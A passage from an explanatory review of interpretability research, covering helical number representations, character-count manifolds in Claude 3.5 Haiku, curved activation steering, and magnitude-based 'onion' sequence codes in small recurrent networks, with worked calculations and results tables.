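Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, followed the computation further. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of them correctly. In GPT-J's activations for single numbers, they found a component that grows roughly in proportion to the number, together with components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They added a period of 100 and modelled the activation for the number a as

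h(a) = C·B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix that they fitted to the activations. One circle combined with a line gives an ordinary helix, and here four circles share the line. For T = 2 the sine is always zero, so this "circle" is really just two points on a line, one for even numbers and one for odd.

Adding angles on a circle gives the sum modulo the circle's period. For 37 + 45, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 252° and 180°, which add to 72° after a full turn, the position of the last digit, 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 133.2° and 162°, which add to 295.2°, the position of 82.

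To test whether a helix describes the activations, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.2 on average. Inserting the real activation raised it by 8.3, the nine largest principal components by 6.1, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula can't fit just any data.

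In their account, attention heads in GPT-J, mostly between layers 9 and 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The feed-forward layers from 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the helix for the sum described the activation at the last token better than 27 principal components did. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier attributed such arithmetic to a collection of rules of thumb in individual neurons.

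The helix doesn't fully describe how these models represent numbers. It did worse than the principal components when the task was dividing by five, multiplying by 1.5 or solving x − a = 0 for x. GPT-J's activations also jump at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

### Counting the characters in a line

Days and digits lie on circles because they repeat. The number of characters in a line of text also lies on a curve, although it doesn't repeat. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

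Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of its variance required six dimensions. Replacing the activation's component in these six dimensions with the average for another count was enough to change where the model broke the line. A linear probe after layer 1 explained 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985), but this accuracy does not show that the model stores the count on a line.

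The same curve appeared as ten directions in a model related to the sparse autoencoder. Each direction was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and two were usually active at a time. Together they reproduced the curve well, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues consider the ten directions and the curve both valid descriptions of the same thing, but find the curve simpler. They first tried one-dimensional probes and made no progress, partly because they did not know which quantities to look for.

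### Why the curve bends

A long line is a poor way to separate many values. To represent 150 counts on a line, the model would have to place them far enough apart to distinguish neighbours despite noise. If each step has length δ, the last count lies 149δ from the first. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before most computations, which preserves differences in angle but not in length.

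At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own orthogonal axis. This would take 150 dimensions, and the vectors for 42 and 43 would be no more similar than those for any other two counts. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise. Neighbouring counts have similar vectors, distant counts have dissimilar ones, and all the vectors have about the same length.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised case in which each of 150 points on a ring must be similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others. This is easy in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in five dimensions keeps the five largest components of the table of similarities, which are waves of different frequencies around the ring. These are too few to form a sharp peak without ripples on either side, so similarity falls below zero as the distance between points grows and then becomes positive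 again. Claude's representations of character counts show the same ripples, as did a simulation in which 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions attracted their neighbours and repelled all other points.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe a more general theory by Modell and co-authors, who formally define such curves and propose that the cosines between activations encode how a feature's values relate to one another. If similar dates, years or colours need small angles between their activations and dissimilar ones need large angles, the activations have to follow the arrangement of the values. Modell and co-authors found curves for all three, shaped rather like the seam of a baseball in three dimensions. The idealised ring helps explain why these curves bend, but it assumes the desired similarities and doesn't explain how training on text produces them.

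### Comparing two counts

The curve also allows attention heads, which compare tokens by dot products, to detect that a line is nearly full. Suppose, to simplify, that a count of i characters and a line width of k lie on the same circle, at the angles iθ and kθ. If the head's weights rotate the count by a further εθ, the dot product is

cos((i + ε − k)θ)

The dot product is greatest when i + ε = k, where i is the character count and k is the line length. With ε = 5 and lines of 50 characters, the head responds most strongly at the 45th character. With lines of 80 characters, the same head responds most strongly at the 75th. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i·k and would keep growing with the count. A single circle gives a broad peak, and the extra dimensions of the real curve narrow that peak.

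Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that work this way, each with a different offset ε. One head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the sum of several heads' outputs varied evenly with the number of characters left. Near the end of the network, the model represents this number and the length of the next word in roughly orthogonal subspaces, so a single hyperplane can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

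They used this account to predict how to mislead the model. Some of the heads that attend to the last line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting these characters into ordinary text drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a much weaker effect.

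### Steering along a curve

If the values of a feature lie on a curve, adding a steering vector moves the activation off the curve. On the circle of weekdays, for example, the midpoint of the straight line between Monday and Thursday doesn't correspond to a day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) measured the consequences in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The prompts were random whole numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution.

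With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the average activations for means between 300 and 700 formed a curve. To steer the model from a mean of 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. The mean of the predictions reached 500, but their standard deviation rose far above 100. When the researchers moved the activation along the curve instead, the mean also reached 500 and the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

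This is a clear demonstration, but Sarfati and colleagues knew the curve in advance, and nobody knows it for behaviours such as seeking power. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates a curved path from examples. The method in effect lists the products of up to three entries of each activation and finds the directions along which these products vary most. These directions define a new space. The method takes a straight step in that space, estimates which activation corresponds to the result, and adds back whatever the space did not capture. Because the products depend non-linearly on the activation, the same step moves different activations in different directions.

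They compared this with ordinary difference-of-means steering in two small models. For multiple-choice questions, they measured how many percentage points the probability of the matching answer rose. For open-ended text, they measured how much another model's rating of the trait rose on a 100-point scale.

| Behaviour or trait | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved |
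|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

Curved steering did better in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions (the first four rows), but in only three of the eight on open-ended text, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. The largest gain and one of the losses were both on corrigibility, in different models.

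Even the clear gains don't show that the models store these behaviours on curves. As the previous section explained, a constant vector can fail because the right direction depends on another feature, such as the order of the answer options. Products of entries can capture this dependence, so curved steering could work even if every feature involved were one-dimensional.

Raval and colleagues also propose a direct measure of curvature, the ratio of the shortest path along a learned surface to the straight-line distance between its ends. The ratio was well above 1 in many places. However, as they define it, the path is measured in the units of activation space and the straight line in those of a compressed space inside the network that learned the surface, so even a flat surface can have a ratio above 1. If the network stretched a flat surface threefold, for example, the ratio would be 3 everywhere.

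### Curved features and the linear representation hypothesis

The circles for days and months, the helix and the character counts are strong evidence against the claim that every feature lies on a single line, because interventions show that the models use them. But these shapes are compatible with addition and scaling, which Olah kept as the meaning of "linear". Engels and colleagues agree. They say their features are linear because each occupies a small linear subspace, and that in their title they deny only that the subspace is one-dimensional.

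Engels and colleagues also have some direct evidence for scaling. In GPT-2, the distance from the centre of the circle reflected how intensely a day was present, so the structure resembled a cone. In Mistral, they moved the activation to points throughout the circle's plane, from the centre out to twice the normal radius. The angle, not the distance, determined which day the model treated as the starting point.

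Addition is harder to test because it concerns several features at once. The only result in this section that might be evidence against it comes from Sarfati and colleagues, who tested whether the average activation for any μ and σ is the sum of a part that depends only on μ and a part that depends only on σ. They fitted one curve to the activations with σ = 100 and another to those with μ = 500, then added the two displacements to predict the averages for other combinations of μ and σ. The predictions clearly missed the true averages.

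This would refute addition if the model represented μ and σ as separate features, but it may represent other quantities. The logarithm of a normal distribution is

log p(y) = (μ/σ²)·y − (1/(2σ²))·y² + constant

A model could produce every such distribution by adding two fixed vectors, one with strength μ/σ² that raises the scores in proportion to y, and another with strength 1/(2σ²) that lowers them in proportion to y². This code is additive, but it would fail the test because the effect of μ depends on σ. Raising the mean from 500 to 600 changes the first strength by 0.01 when σ is 100, and by 0.04 when σ is 50. The same problem arose with black and white discs in Othello, where the linear features were not the ones researchers had named. Llama doesn't follow this code exactly, since a straight path from 300 to 700 would then have kept the spread at 100. The example shows only that the failed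 prediction is weak evidence against addition.

A defender of the hypothesis could also treat μ and σ together as one two-dimensional feature whose values form a curved surface. That would remove the conflict, but if researchers may merge any two features that fail to add, no failure of addition can count against the hypothesis. In the extreme, the whole activation becomes a single feature. Multi-dimensional features keep the hypothesis testable only if they remain small and researchers have evidence for them apart from the failure itself. For the weekday circle, interventions on its plane provide that evidence. The magnitude code poses a different problem because it violates the scaling property that the circles satisfy.

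## How a sequence can be stored by magnitude

In a magnitude code, the direction of a token's vector identifies the token, and the vector's length gives the token's position in the sequence. Csordás and colleagues proposed that their smallest recurrent networks use such a code, and they built a toy model of it that is simple enough to follow by hand. The toy model reads a sequence of tokens into a single vector and then repeats the sequence in order.

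### Writing and peeling

The toy model keeps a memory vector h, which starts at zero, and a number s, the current scale, which starts at 1. For each incoming token with the vector x, it makes two updates:

h ← h + s·x

s ← γ·s

Csordás and colleagues set γ to 0.4. After n tokens with the vectors x₁ to xₙ, the memory is

h = x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹xₙ

Suppose there are three tokens with the vectors a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The sequence b, a, c then gives

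h = 1·b + 0.4·a + 0.16·c = (0.4, 1, 0.16)

The other five orders of these tokens give the same three numbers in different places.

When the input ends, the toy model sets the scale to −1. It then outputs the token with the largest entry in h and receives that token back as its next input. Because the scale is negative, the rule that added tokens to the memory now subtracts them.

| Memory (a, b, c) | Output | Subtracted next |
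|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 1, 0.16) | b | 1·b |
| (0.4, 0, 0.16) | a | 0.4·a |
| (0, 0, 0.16) | c | 0.16·c |

This procedure is called peeling, and Csordás and colleagues call the code an onion representation because each subtraction removes one layer and exposes the next. Peeling depends on autoregressive decoding. Without its own outputs as input, the toy model would subtract nothing and output b at every step.

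Csordás and colleagues fixed the scales by hand, including the change to −1, and trained only the token vectors and the linear map that turns h into scores for the possible outputs. All five training runs, each from a different random starting point, reached perfect accuracy on the validation sequences. A real recurrent network has a harder task, because it must also keep the scale in its hidden state and learn when to change it.

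### Repeated tokens and the limit on γ

If a token occurs twice, its two contributions point in the same direction and add up. The sequence b, c, c gives (0, 1, 0.4 + 0.16) = (0, 1, 0.56). The model outputs b and subtracts its contribution, which leaves 0.56 in the entry for c. It then outputs c and subtracts 0.4, which leaves 0.16, and outputs c again.

If no token could occur twice, any γ between 0 and 1 would work, since the entries 1, γ, γ² and so on would be in the right order. Because tokens can repeat, γ needs an upper limit below 1. With γ = 0.6, for example, the entry for *a* in the sequence *b*, *a*, *a*, *a* is 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 = 1.176. This is more than the entry for *b*, which is 1, so the model would wrongly output *a* first.

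In the worst case, every later token is the same. Their combined scale is then less than

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

which is below 1 if γ is below 0.5. The first token's entry is then the largest, however long the sequence is. For γ = 0.4 the later tokens add up to less than 2/3, so the first token leads by more than a third of its own scale. After the model subtracts the first token, the memory has the same form as before, multiplied by γ, so the argument also applies to the second token and all the others.

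The token vectors don't have to be orthogonal. Csordás and colleagues do not work this case out, but the same condition on γ is enough if all token vectors have length 1 and the dot product of any two different ones lies between −1/3 and 1/3. Let the model score each token by the dot product of its vector with h. If x is the first token, v is a rival and μ is their dot product, the first token by itself gives x a lead of 1 − μ. A later token with scale γᵏ reduces this lead by at most γᵏ(1 − μ). A copy of v reduces it by exactly that much. Any third token w changes it by γᵏ(x·w − v·w), which is never below −2γᵏ/3, and 1 − μ is at least 2/3. The lead therefore stays above

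(1 − μ)(1 − γ/(1 − γ))

which is positive whenever γ is below 0.5. A magnitude code can thus use superposition as well, and store sequences from a vocabulary with more tokens than the activation has dimensions.

### A separate subspace for each position

In an ordinary linear code for the same task, each position has its own subspace. With three tokens and three positions, the activation could consist of three blocks of three numbers, so that b, a, c becomes

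(0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1)

One can check whether a is the second token by reading the fourth number, and can change the second token by overwriting the second block without knowing what it contained.

In the magnitude code, adding 0.4(c − a) changes the second token from a to c. This turns (0.4, 1, 0.16), the activation for b, a, c, into (0, 1, 0.56), the activation for b, c, c. But one has to know that the old token was a, which requires identifying and subtracting b first. Reading the ninth token requires doing this for the eight tokens before it, and any mistake affects the tokens after it. If the model misread the first token of b, a, c as c, it would subtract c and be left with (0.4, 1, −0.84). It would then output b, subtract 0.4·b and output b again.

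A magnitude code saves space. The task that Csordás and colleagues gave their networks has 30 tokens and up to nine positions. A code with separate subspaces has to distinguish 270 combinations of token and position (the paper's figure is 300), while a magnitude code has to distinguish only 30 directions. A linear code could use superposition to fit its 270 vectors into fewer dimensions, but the vectors would then interfere with each other.

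Csordás and colleagues point out that the magnitude code suits only tasks that require recalling a sequence in its original order or in reverse. To recall it in reverse, a network can multiply the whole memory by γ before adding each new token, so the latest token is always the largest. Neither version gives direct access to a token in the middle, so it is unclear how useful such codes would be in more complex tasks.

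### Why a linear probe cannot identify the second token

No linear probe can detect from the toy model's activation whether a particular token is second. The proof is simple, though Csordás and colleagues do not give it. Consider the six orders of a, b and c, and suppose a probe's score were positive exactly when a is second.

For each position of a, there are two possible orders of b and c. Averaging the two activations gives the following:

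| Position of a | Average activation | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0.28, 0.28) | No |
| Second | (0.4, 0.58, 0.58) | Yes |
| Third | (0.16, 0.7, 0.7) | No |

The three entries always add up to 1.56, so the averages for b and c depend only on the entry for a, and the three average activations lie on a straight line. The middle row is between the other two:

(0.4, 0.58, 0.58) = 2/7·(1, 0.28, 0.28) + 5/7·(0.16, 0.7, 0.7)

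A probe's score for an average of activations is the average of its scores for those activations. If the probe is right whenever a is first or third, its scores for the first and last rows are not positive. Its score for the middle row is a weighted average of those two scores, so it can't be positive either. But to be right whenever a is second, the probe must give a positive score to both orders in which a is second, and therefore to their average, which is the middle row. So no probe can be right for every order.

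The six activations form the corners of a hexagon, and the two orders with a in second place are at opposite corners. A straight line can separate one of these corners from the rest, but it cannot separate both from the other four. The best linear probe is therefore right for five of the six orders, compared with four for a probe that always answers "no".

The proof works for any γ between 0 and 1. It also works for larger vocabularies, if we average over all the ways to fill the other positions with other tokens. When a token may be missing from the sequence, the same problem arises in telling whether it is third, because its entry is then 0.16, which lies between 0 if it is absent and 0.4 if it is second. But a linear probe can always identify the first token, because a token's entry is at least 1 if it is first and below 2/3 if it is not.

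A non-linear probe can read later positions, but if it has only one hidden layer, it may have to be very large. Consider all sequences of three tokens that contain only v and w. In increasing order, the possible entries for v are

0, 0.16, 0.4, 0.56, 1, 1.16, 1.4, 1.56

The correct answer to "Is v third?" alternates between "no" and "yes" along this list, so it changes seven times. For position j, it changes 2ʲ − 1 times. All these activations lie on a straight line, and along any line the output of a probe with one hidden layer of n ReLUs has at most n + 1 straight pieces. The probe's answer can change at most once on each piece, so the probe needs at least 2ʲ − 2 ReLUs, which is 6 for the third position and 510 for the ninth.

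A deeper network can decode and remove one token per layer, using only a few ReLUs for each vocabulary token in each layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* likewise argues that non-linear codes take extra layers to decode. A recurrent network that decodes autoregressively doesn't need the extra layers, because it reuses the same weights for each token.

### In what sense the code is non-linear

The magnitude code is a sum of vectors, so it is not obvious why it should count as non-linear. Let z(v, j) be 1 if token v is at position j and 0 otherwise. The activation is then

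h = Σ z(v, j)·γʲ⁻¹v

where the sum runs over all tokens and positions. This has exactly the form that Elhage and colleagues gave in 2022, with the vector γʲ⁻¹v for the feature "v is at position j". Csordás and colleagues use the same fact when they describe how to convert between hidden states and features in their trained networks. Getting from the features back to the hidden state takes only a weighted sum of token vectors, plus whatever part of the hidden state the tokens don't account for. The step from the hidden state to the features is the non-linear one.

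Whether the code fits the linear representation hypothesis therefore depends on which version of the hypothesis is used. These judgments are based on an analysis of the toy model, and Csordás and colleagues did not make them.

| Version | Does the magnitude code fit it? |
|---|---|
| The activation is a sum of feature vectors | Yes, with one vector for each combination of token and position |
| Each feature has a direction of its own | No, because a token has the same direction at every position |
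| Olah's scaling property | No, because a shorter vector means a later position |
| Linear accessibility | Only for the token in first position |
| Formation, as Lee and colleagues define it | Depends on the feature and on the inputs |
| Weak hypothesis | Yes, because the first token is linearly readable |

The failure of scaling is the most important of these for Olah's definition. He notes in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that scaling implies any change of meaning must change the angle. In the magnitude code, moving the token *a* from first to second place changes its contribution from (1, 0, 0) to (0.4, 0, 0), which shortens the vector without changing its angle.

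If a token is always either present or absent, the code never has to represent "a is first" at a strength of 0.4, but peeling works only because it assumes that every token has full strength. The compressed-sensing decoder that Garg and colleagues use, which minimises the features' total strength, does not assume this. Given (0.4, 1, 0.16), the correct answer has three features at strength 1, for a total of 3. The decoder would instead put all three tokens in first place, with strengths of 0.4, 1 and 0.16, because these add up to only 1.56.

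Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory of atomic features excludes the code for the same reason. It requires that no small combination of feature vectors cancel out, but 0.4 times the vector for "a is first" minus the vector for "a is second" is exactly zero.

The verdict on formation depends on how one describes the feature. Lee and colleagues list the feature in this case as token position. If every sequence contains a, b and c exactly once, a linear function of a's entry can estimate where a stands:

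position of a ≈ 3.17 − 2.38·(entry for a)

This gives 0.79, 2.22 and 2.79 for the first, second and third positions, which round to the correct numbers. A linear readout can therefore recover a's position, although no linear probe can determine whether a is second. This is because the position only increases as the entry shrinks, while the answer to the yes-or-no question changes from "no" to "yes" and back. With five or more different tokens, the entries for later positions are so close together near zero that no linear function can estimate every position to within half a position.

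### Does it refute the strong hypothesis?

Csordás and colleagues present the code as a counterexample to the strong hypothesis. In a linear code, anyone who has found the subspace for a position can read or change its token without affecting the others. In the magnitude code, every direction cuts across several layers of the onion, so no direction or subspace contains only the second token, even though a network that repeats the sequence has to produce that token. Their argument challenges the claim that features are directions. It doesn't address whether features are one-dimensional, so it doesn't depend on whether circular features count as linear.

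Elhage and colleagues anticipated a defence against such cases. They remark that even non-linear codes "can be seen as linear representations with more exotic features". In an appendix, they describe a code that packs two numbers x and y, both at least 0 and less than 1, into a single number:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y)/Z

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If Z is 10, x is 0.37 and y is 0.82, then t is 0.382. The first decimal digit gives x roughly, and the remaining digits give y exactly. A network cannot reproduce the abrupt jumps of rounding, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues found that even a coarse version with Z = 3 preserved random values of x and y better than a linear code that stored one of them or their average.

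They nevertheless doubt that models use such codes widely. If some do, they think researchers could treat the direction that holds t as an ordinary linear feature and work out how the network packs and unpacks it, as with any other computation. They think the code would be a fundamental obstacle only if a model carried out complex computations without unpacking it, which they consider unlikely.

For the toy model, this defence would replace features such as "a is second" with one feature for each token, the size of its entry in h. Each of these features has its own direction, and a linear probe can read it exactly. The toy model also compares these entries whenever it chooses an output, which gives some independent reason to accept them as features. The Othello case showed that a code can look non-linear until researchers choose the right features.

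The comparison with Othello is limited, however, because "mine" and "yours" directly explained which moves OthelloGPT predicted to be legal, whereas an entry of 0.56 explains the toy model's output only after one works out that it equals 0.4 + 0.16. That decoding is the non-linear step that the defence was supposed to make unnecessary. If packed numbers count as ordinary features, a single direction can hold an entire sequence of symbols, and the strong hypothesis rules out very little.

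It therefore seems reasonable to count the token at each position as a feature, especially when the task is to reproduce those tokens. If so, a network that uses the magnitude code is a counterexample to the strong hypothesis, but not to the weaker claim that activations are sums of feature vectors.

Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* originally stated the strong hypothesis as a claim about "all (or the vast majority of)" the features that neural networks use. Lee and colleagues leave out the words in brackets when they restate it. This omission matters because one small network can refute a claim about all features, but not a claim about the vast majority of them. The toy model alone refutes neither claim, because Csordás and colleagues designed its code, and only a code learned in training can count against a claim about what networks learn.

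Csordás and colleagues tested only gated recurrent networks, so the onion code is limited evidence about transformers. Braun lists it among the reasons to doubt the strong hypothesis and concludes that the hypothesis is almost certainly false for transformers, but that conclusion has to rest on other evidence.

### How precision limits the length of a sequence

With γ = 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of 0.4⁸, or about 0.00066, so an error of that size in the activation is enough to hide it. In a code with separate subspaces, the ninth token can be as large as the first. So the magnitude code uses fewer dimensions but requires much greater precision.

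One limit comes from the format in which a computer stores numbers. In bf16, a 16-bit format common in training neural networks, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and adding less than half of this gap to 1 gives 1 again after rounding. Suppose a token has its own axis and occurs first in the sequence, which sets its entry to 1, and then once more later. If the second occurrence is in seventh place, it adds 0.0041 to the entry, just enough to register. In eighth place, it adds only 0.0016 and is lost to rounding. With the more precise 32-bit format, the last place that registers is the nineteenth.

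A γ closer to 0.5 would use up precision more slowly. Each position takes log₂(1/γ) binary digits, which is 1.3 for γ = 0.4 and approaches 1 as γ approaches 0.5. But a larger γ also reduces the first token's margin over the other tokens, so smaller errors can change the output.

Csordás and colleagues found that their trained networks could easily use the code even in bf16. They suggest that the networks may store the same information in several entries of the hidden state and combine them. A calculation supports this. If a token's vector is spread over 64 entries, each entry is about an eighth as large as it would be if the token used only one, and so are the rounding errors. These errors are roughly independent, so they mostly don't add up along any one direction. Each position needs a factor of 2.5 in precision, so an eightfold gain would raise the limit from seven tokens to about nine,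 the length of the longest sequence in their task. This estimate is approximate because trained networks learn their own scales and make rounding errors at every step. Csordás and colleagues leave open how much such a code can hold.

### An older code of the same kind

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, used a similar code to prove that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Their network stores a stack, a list that gives access only to its newest symbol, as a single fraction q. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Adding a symbol I changes q to q/4 + I/2 + 1/4, and removing it changes q to 4q − 2I − 1. To read the newest symbol, the network computes 4q − 2 and replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1. For example, adding 1 to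 an empty stack gives 0.75, and then adding 0 gives 0.4375, which reads as 0. Removing that 0 restores 0.75, which reads as 1. The method works because q is always below 1/2 if the newest symbol is 0 and at least 3/4 if it is 1, whatever the older symbols are. The limit of 0.5 on γ creates a similar gap in the toy model. Ordinary binary digits would not allow such simple operations, as Siegelmann and Sontag note, because binary fractions such as 0.0111… and 0.1 can be arbitrarily close together. Their network for simulating a universal Turing machine needs at most 1,058 neurons, but it also needs unlimited precision, because every new symbol makes the fraction longer. They chose the weights themselves instead of training the network, so the proof shows what a recurrent network can compute but not what it would learn.

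## What recurrent networks learned when trained to repeat a sequence

Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks of six sizes to repeat random sequences, then examined how their hidden states stored the tokens. They expected each position in the sequence to have its own linear subspace, but found this only in the largest networks. A second linear hypothesis also failed for the smallest networks, and the researchers then considered a magnitude code.

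### The update gate

The networks are gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design from 2014. At step t, a GRU receives the current token's vector xₜ and computes a new hidden state hₜ from the old one:

zₜ = σ(W_z xₜ + U_z hₜ₋₁ + b_z)

rₜ = σ(W_r xₜ + U_r hₜ₋₁ + b_r)

uₜ = tanh(W_h xₜ + U_h(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) + b_h)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

The matrices W and U and the vectors b are learned weights. The function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. (The paper prints hₜ on the right of the first three equations, but this must be a slip, because hₜ doesn't exist until the fourth.)

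The vector uₜ is the candidate for the new state. The reset gate rₜ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate, and the update gate zₜ controls how much of the candidate goes into the new state. An entry keeps its old value if its update gate is 0 and takes the candidate's value if the gate is 1. At 0.3, the result is 70 per cent the old value and 30 per cent the candidate's. A linear map and a softmax then turn the state into probabilities for the output token. Csordás and colleagues preferred GRUs to the more common LSTM, another gated recurrent network, because a GRU has only one state to intervene on, while an LSTM has two.

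Depending on how the update gate closes, these equations can produce either a magnitude code or separate subspaces. Suppose, as a simplification, that the gate has the same value in every entry and that the candidate is just the current token's vector. With gate values of 1, 0.29 and 0.10, the sequence b, a, c gives:

- after b: h = b
- after a: h = 0.71b + 0.29a
- after c: h = 0.64b + 0.26a + 0.10c

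Each weight is 0.4 times the one before, so this is the toy model's code from the previous section, divided by 1.56. The gate has to close gradually to produce these weights. If it stayed at 0.5, the weights would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the last token would have the largest weight.

If the gate instead closes abruptly, and at different times in different entries, each position gets its own subspace. For example, an entry whose gate stays fully open through the second token and then shuts holds only the second token's value.

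### The repeat task

Each sequence contained one to nine tokens, drawn at random from 30 symbols with repeats allowed. After a special token marked the end of the input, the network had to output the sequence autoregressively in its original order. It used the same weights to read the input and to produce the output, and only errors in the output counted during training.

Csordás and colleagues generated one million training sequences and 5,000 different ones for testing. There are about 20 trillion possible nine-token sequences alone, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising examples. They trained five networks at each of six sizes, from 48 to 1,024 entries in the hidden state. On average, the networks repeated the whole sequence correctly in 95 per cent of tests at size 48 and 97 per cent at size 64. At the larger sizes, the figure rounds to 100 per cent.

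All the interventions and probes act on the hidden state after the last input token, which has to contain the whole sequence.

### Subspaces for tokens and for pairs

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own linear subspace. Csordás and colleagues tested it with the version of distributed alignment search described earlier. They included each position in a swap with probability one half, and counted the swap as successful only if the network then produced the entire expected sequence.

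The second hypothesis was that the networks store overlapping pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the sequence b, a, c, these are (b, a) and (a, c). Pairs are useful in autoregressive decoding because the network can find the pair that begins with the token it has just produced and output the second member. Pairs aren't enough if a token occurs twice. In b, a, b, c, both a and c follow b, so the network would also need to track its position.

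The third hypothesis was the magnitude code. The table shows the percentage accuracy of all three interventions, averaged over the five networks of each size.

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspaces for single tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspaces for pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

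Subspaces for single tokens work at sizes 512 and 1,024, and subspaces for pairs work at 256 and above. Neither works at 48 or 64. A network with a subspace for each token will also pass the test for pairs, so passing that test doesn't show that the largest networks store pairs.

The first two rows are not quite comparable, because the single-token test usually replaced several tokens at once, while the pair test replaced only one. If a typical swap replaced three tokens and errors at different positions were independent, 18 per cent for the whole sequence would correspond to about 56 per cent for each token. The gap between tokens and pairs at size 256 is therefore smaller than it looks. This difference hardly matters for the two smallest sizes, because pair swaps failed almost every time even though they changed only one token.

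### Changing a token by its magnitude

Csordás and colleagues thought of the magnitude code when they plotted the update gates. In a network with 1,024 entries, each gate closed sharply at its own position, but in one with 64 entries, all the gates closed gradually and together, much as in the simplified calculation above.

To test the idea, they replaced the token at position j by adding a scaled difference of two token vectors to the hidden state:

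s(j) = g ⊙ γʲ + βj + b

h′ = h + s(j) ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

Here g, γ, β and b are lists with one learned number for each entry of the hidden state. E contains one learned vector for each symbol, separate from the network's own input vectors. The formula is meant to rely mainly on the exponential term γʲ. Csordás and colleagues trained g, γ, β, b and E but left the network's weights unchanged.

This intervention changed the output as intended in 83 per cent of cases at size 48 and 87 per cent at size 64. It replaces one token at a time, as the pair test does, so the comparable figure is the pair test's 1 per cent. The formula achieves this with relatively few adjustable parameters. At size 64 it has 2,176, while a separate vector for each of the 270 combinations of token and position would need 17,280.

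As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, and accuracy fell to 21 per cent. With these values, the scale is g + b + j, which rises by 1 per position in every entry. The drop shows that not every rule for the scale works, but the control fixes both parameters at once. Fixing only γ would have shown more clearly whether the exponential term is necessary.

This intervention takes its replacement from the learned list E rather than from a second input, and researchers must specify the old token so that the formula can subtract it. Csordás and colleagues prove that the edit is equivalent to swapping features in their proposed code, but acknowledge that E gives the tokens a meaning from outside the network.

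The formula is also more flexible than a pure magnitude code, in which a token keeps the same direction at every position. Each entry has its own γ, so a token's direction can change with its position. For example, if two entries have decay factors of 0.4 and 0.8, a token with the vector (1, 1) is scaled to (0.4, 0.8), (0.16, 0.64) and (0.06, 0.51) at the first three positions. These vectors lie at angles of 63°, 76° and 83° to the first axis. With suitable values of g and β, an entry's scale can also rise over the first few positions and then fall. The accuracy of the edit alone therefore doesn't show that directions were constant in the trained networks, and the paper doesn't report how much they changed.

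### The same edit in networks with linear subspaces

The magnitude intervention also reaches 94 to 95 per cent in the two largest network sizes, where swaps had already shown that each position has its own subspace. Its success alone therefore can't show which code a network uses.

Csordás and colleagues found this surprising. They suggest that it works because the gates in all their networks start open and then close in order as the sequence goes on. In the large networks, different entries close at different positions. The formula can't reproduce a sharp closure in any one entry, but it can give the entries different rates of decay, and together these may imitate the real pattern well enough.

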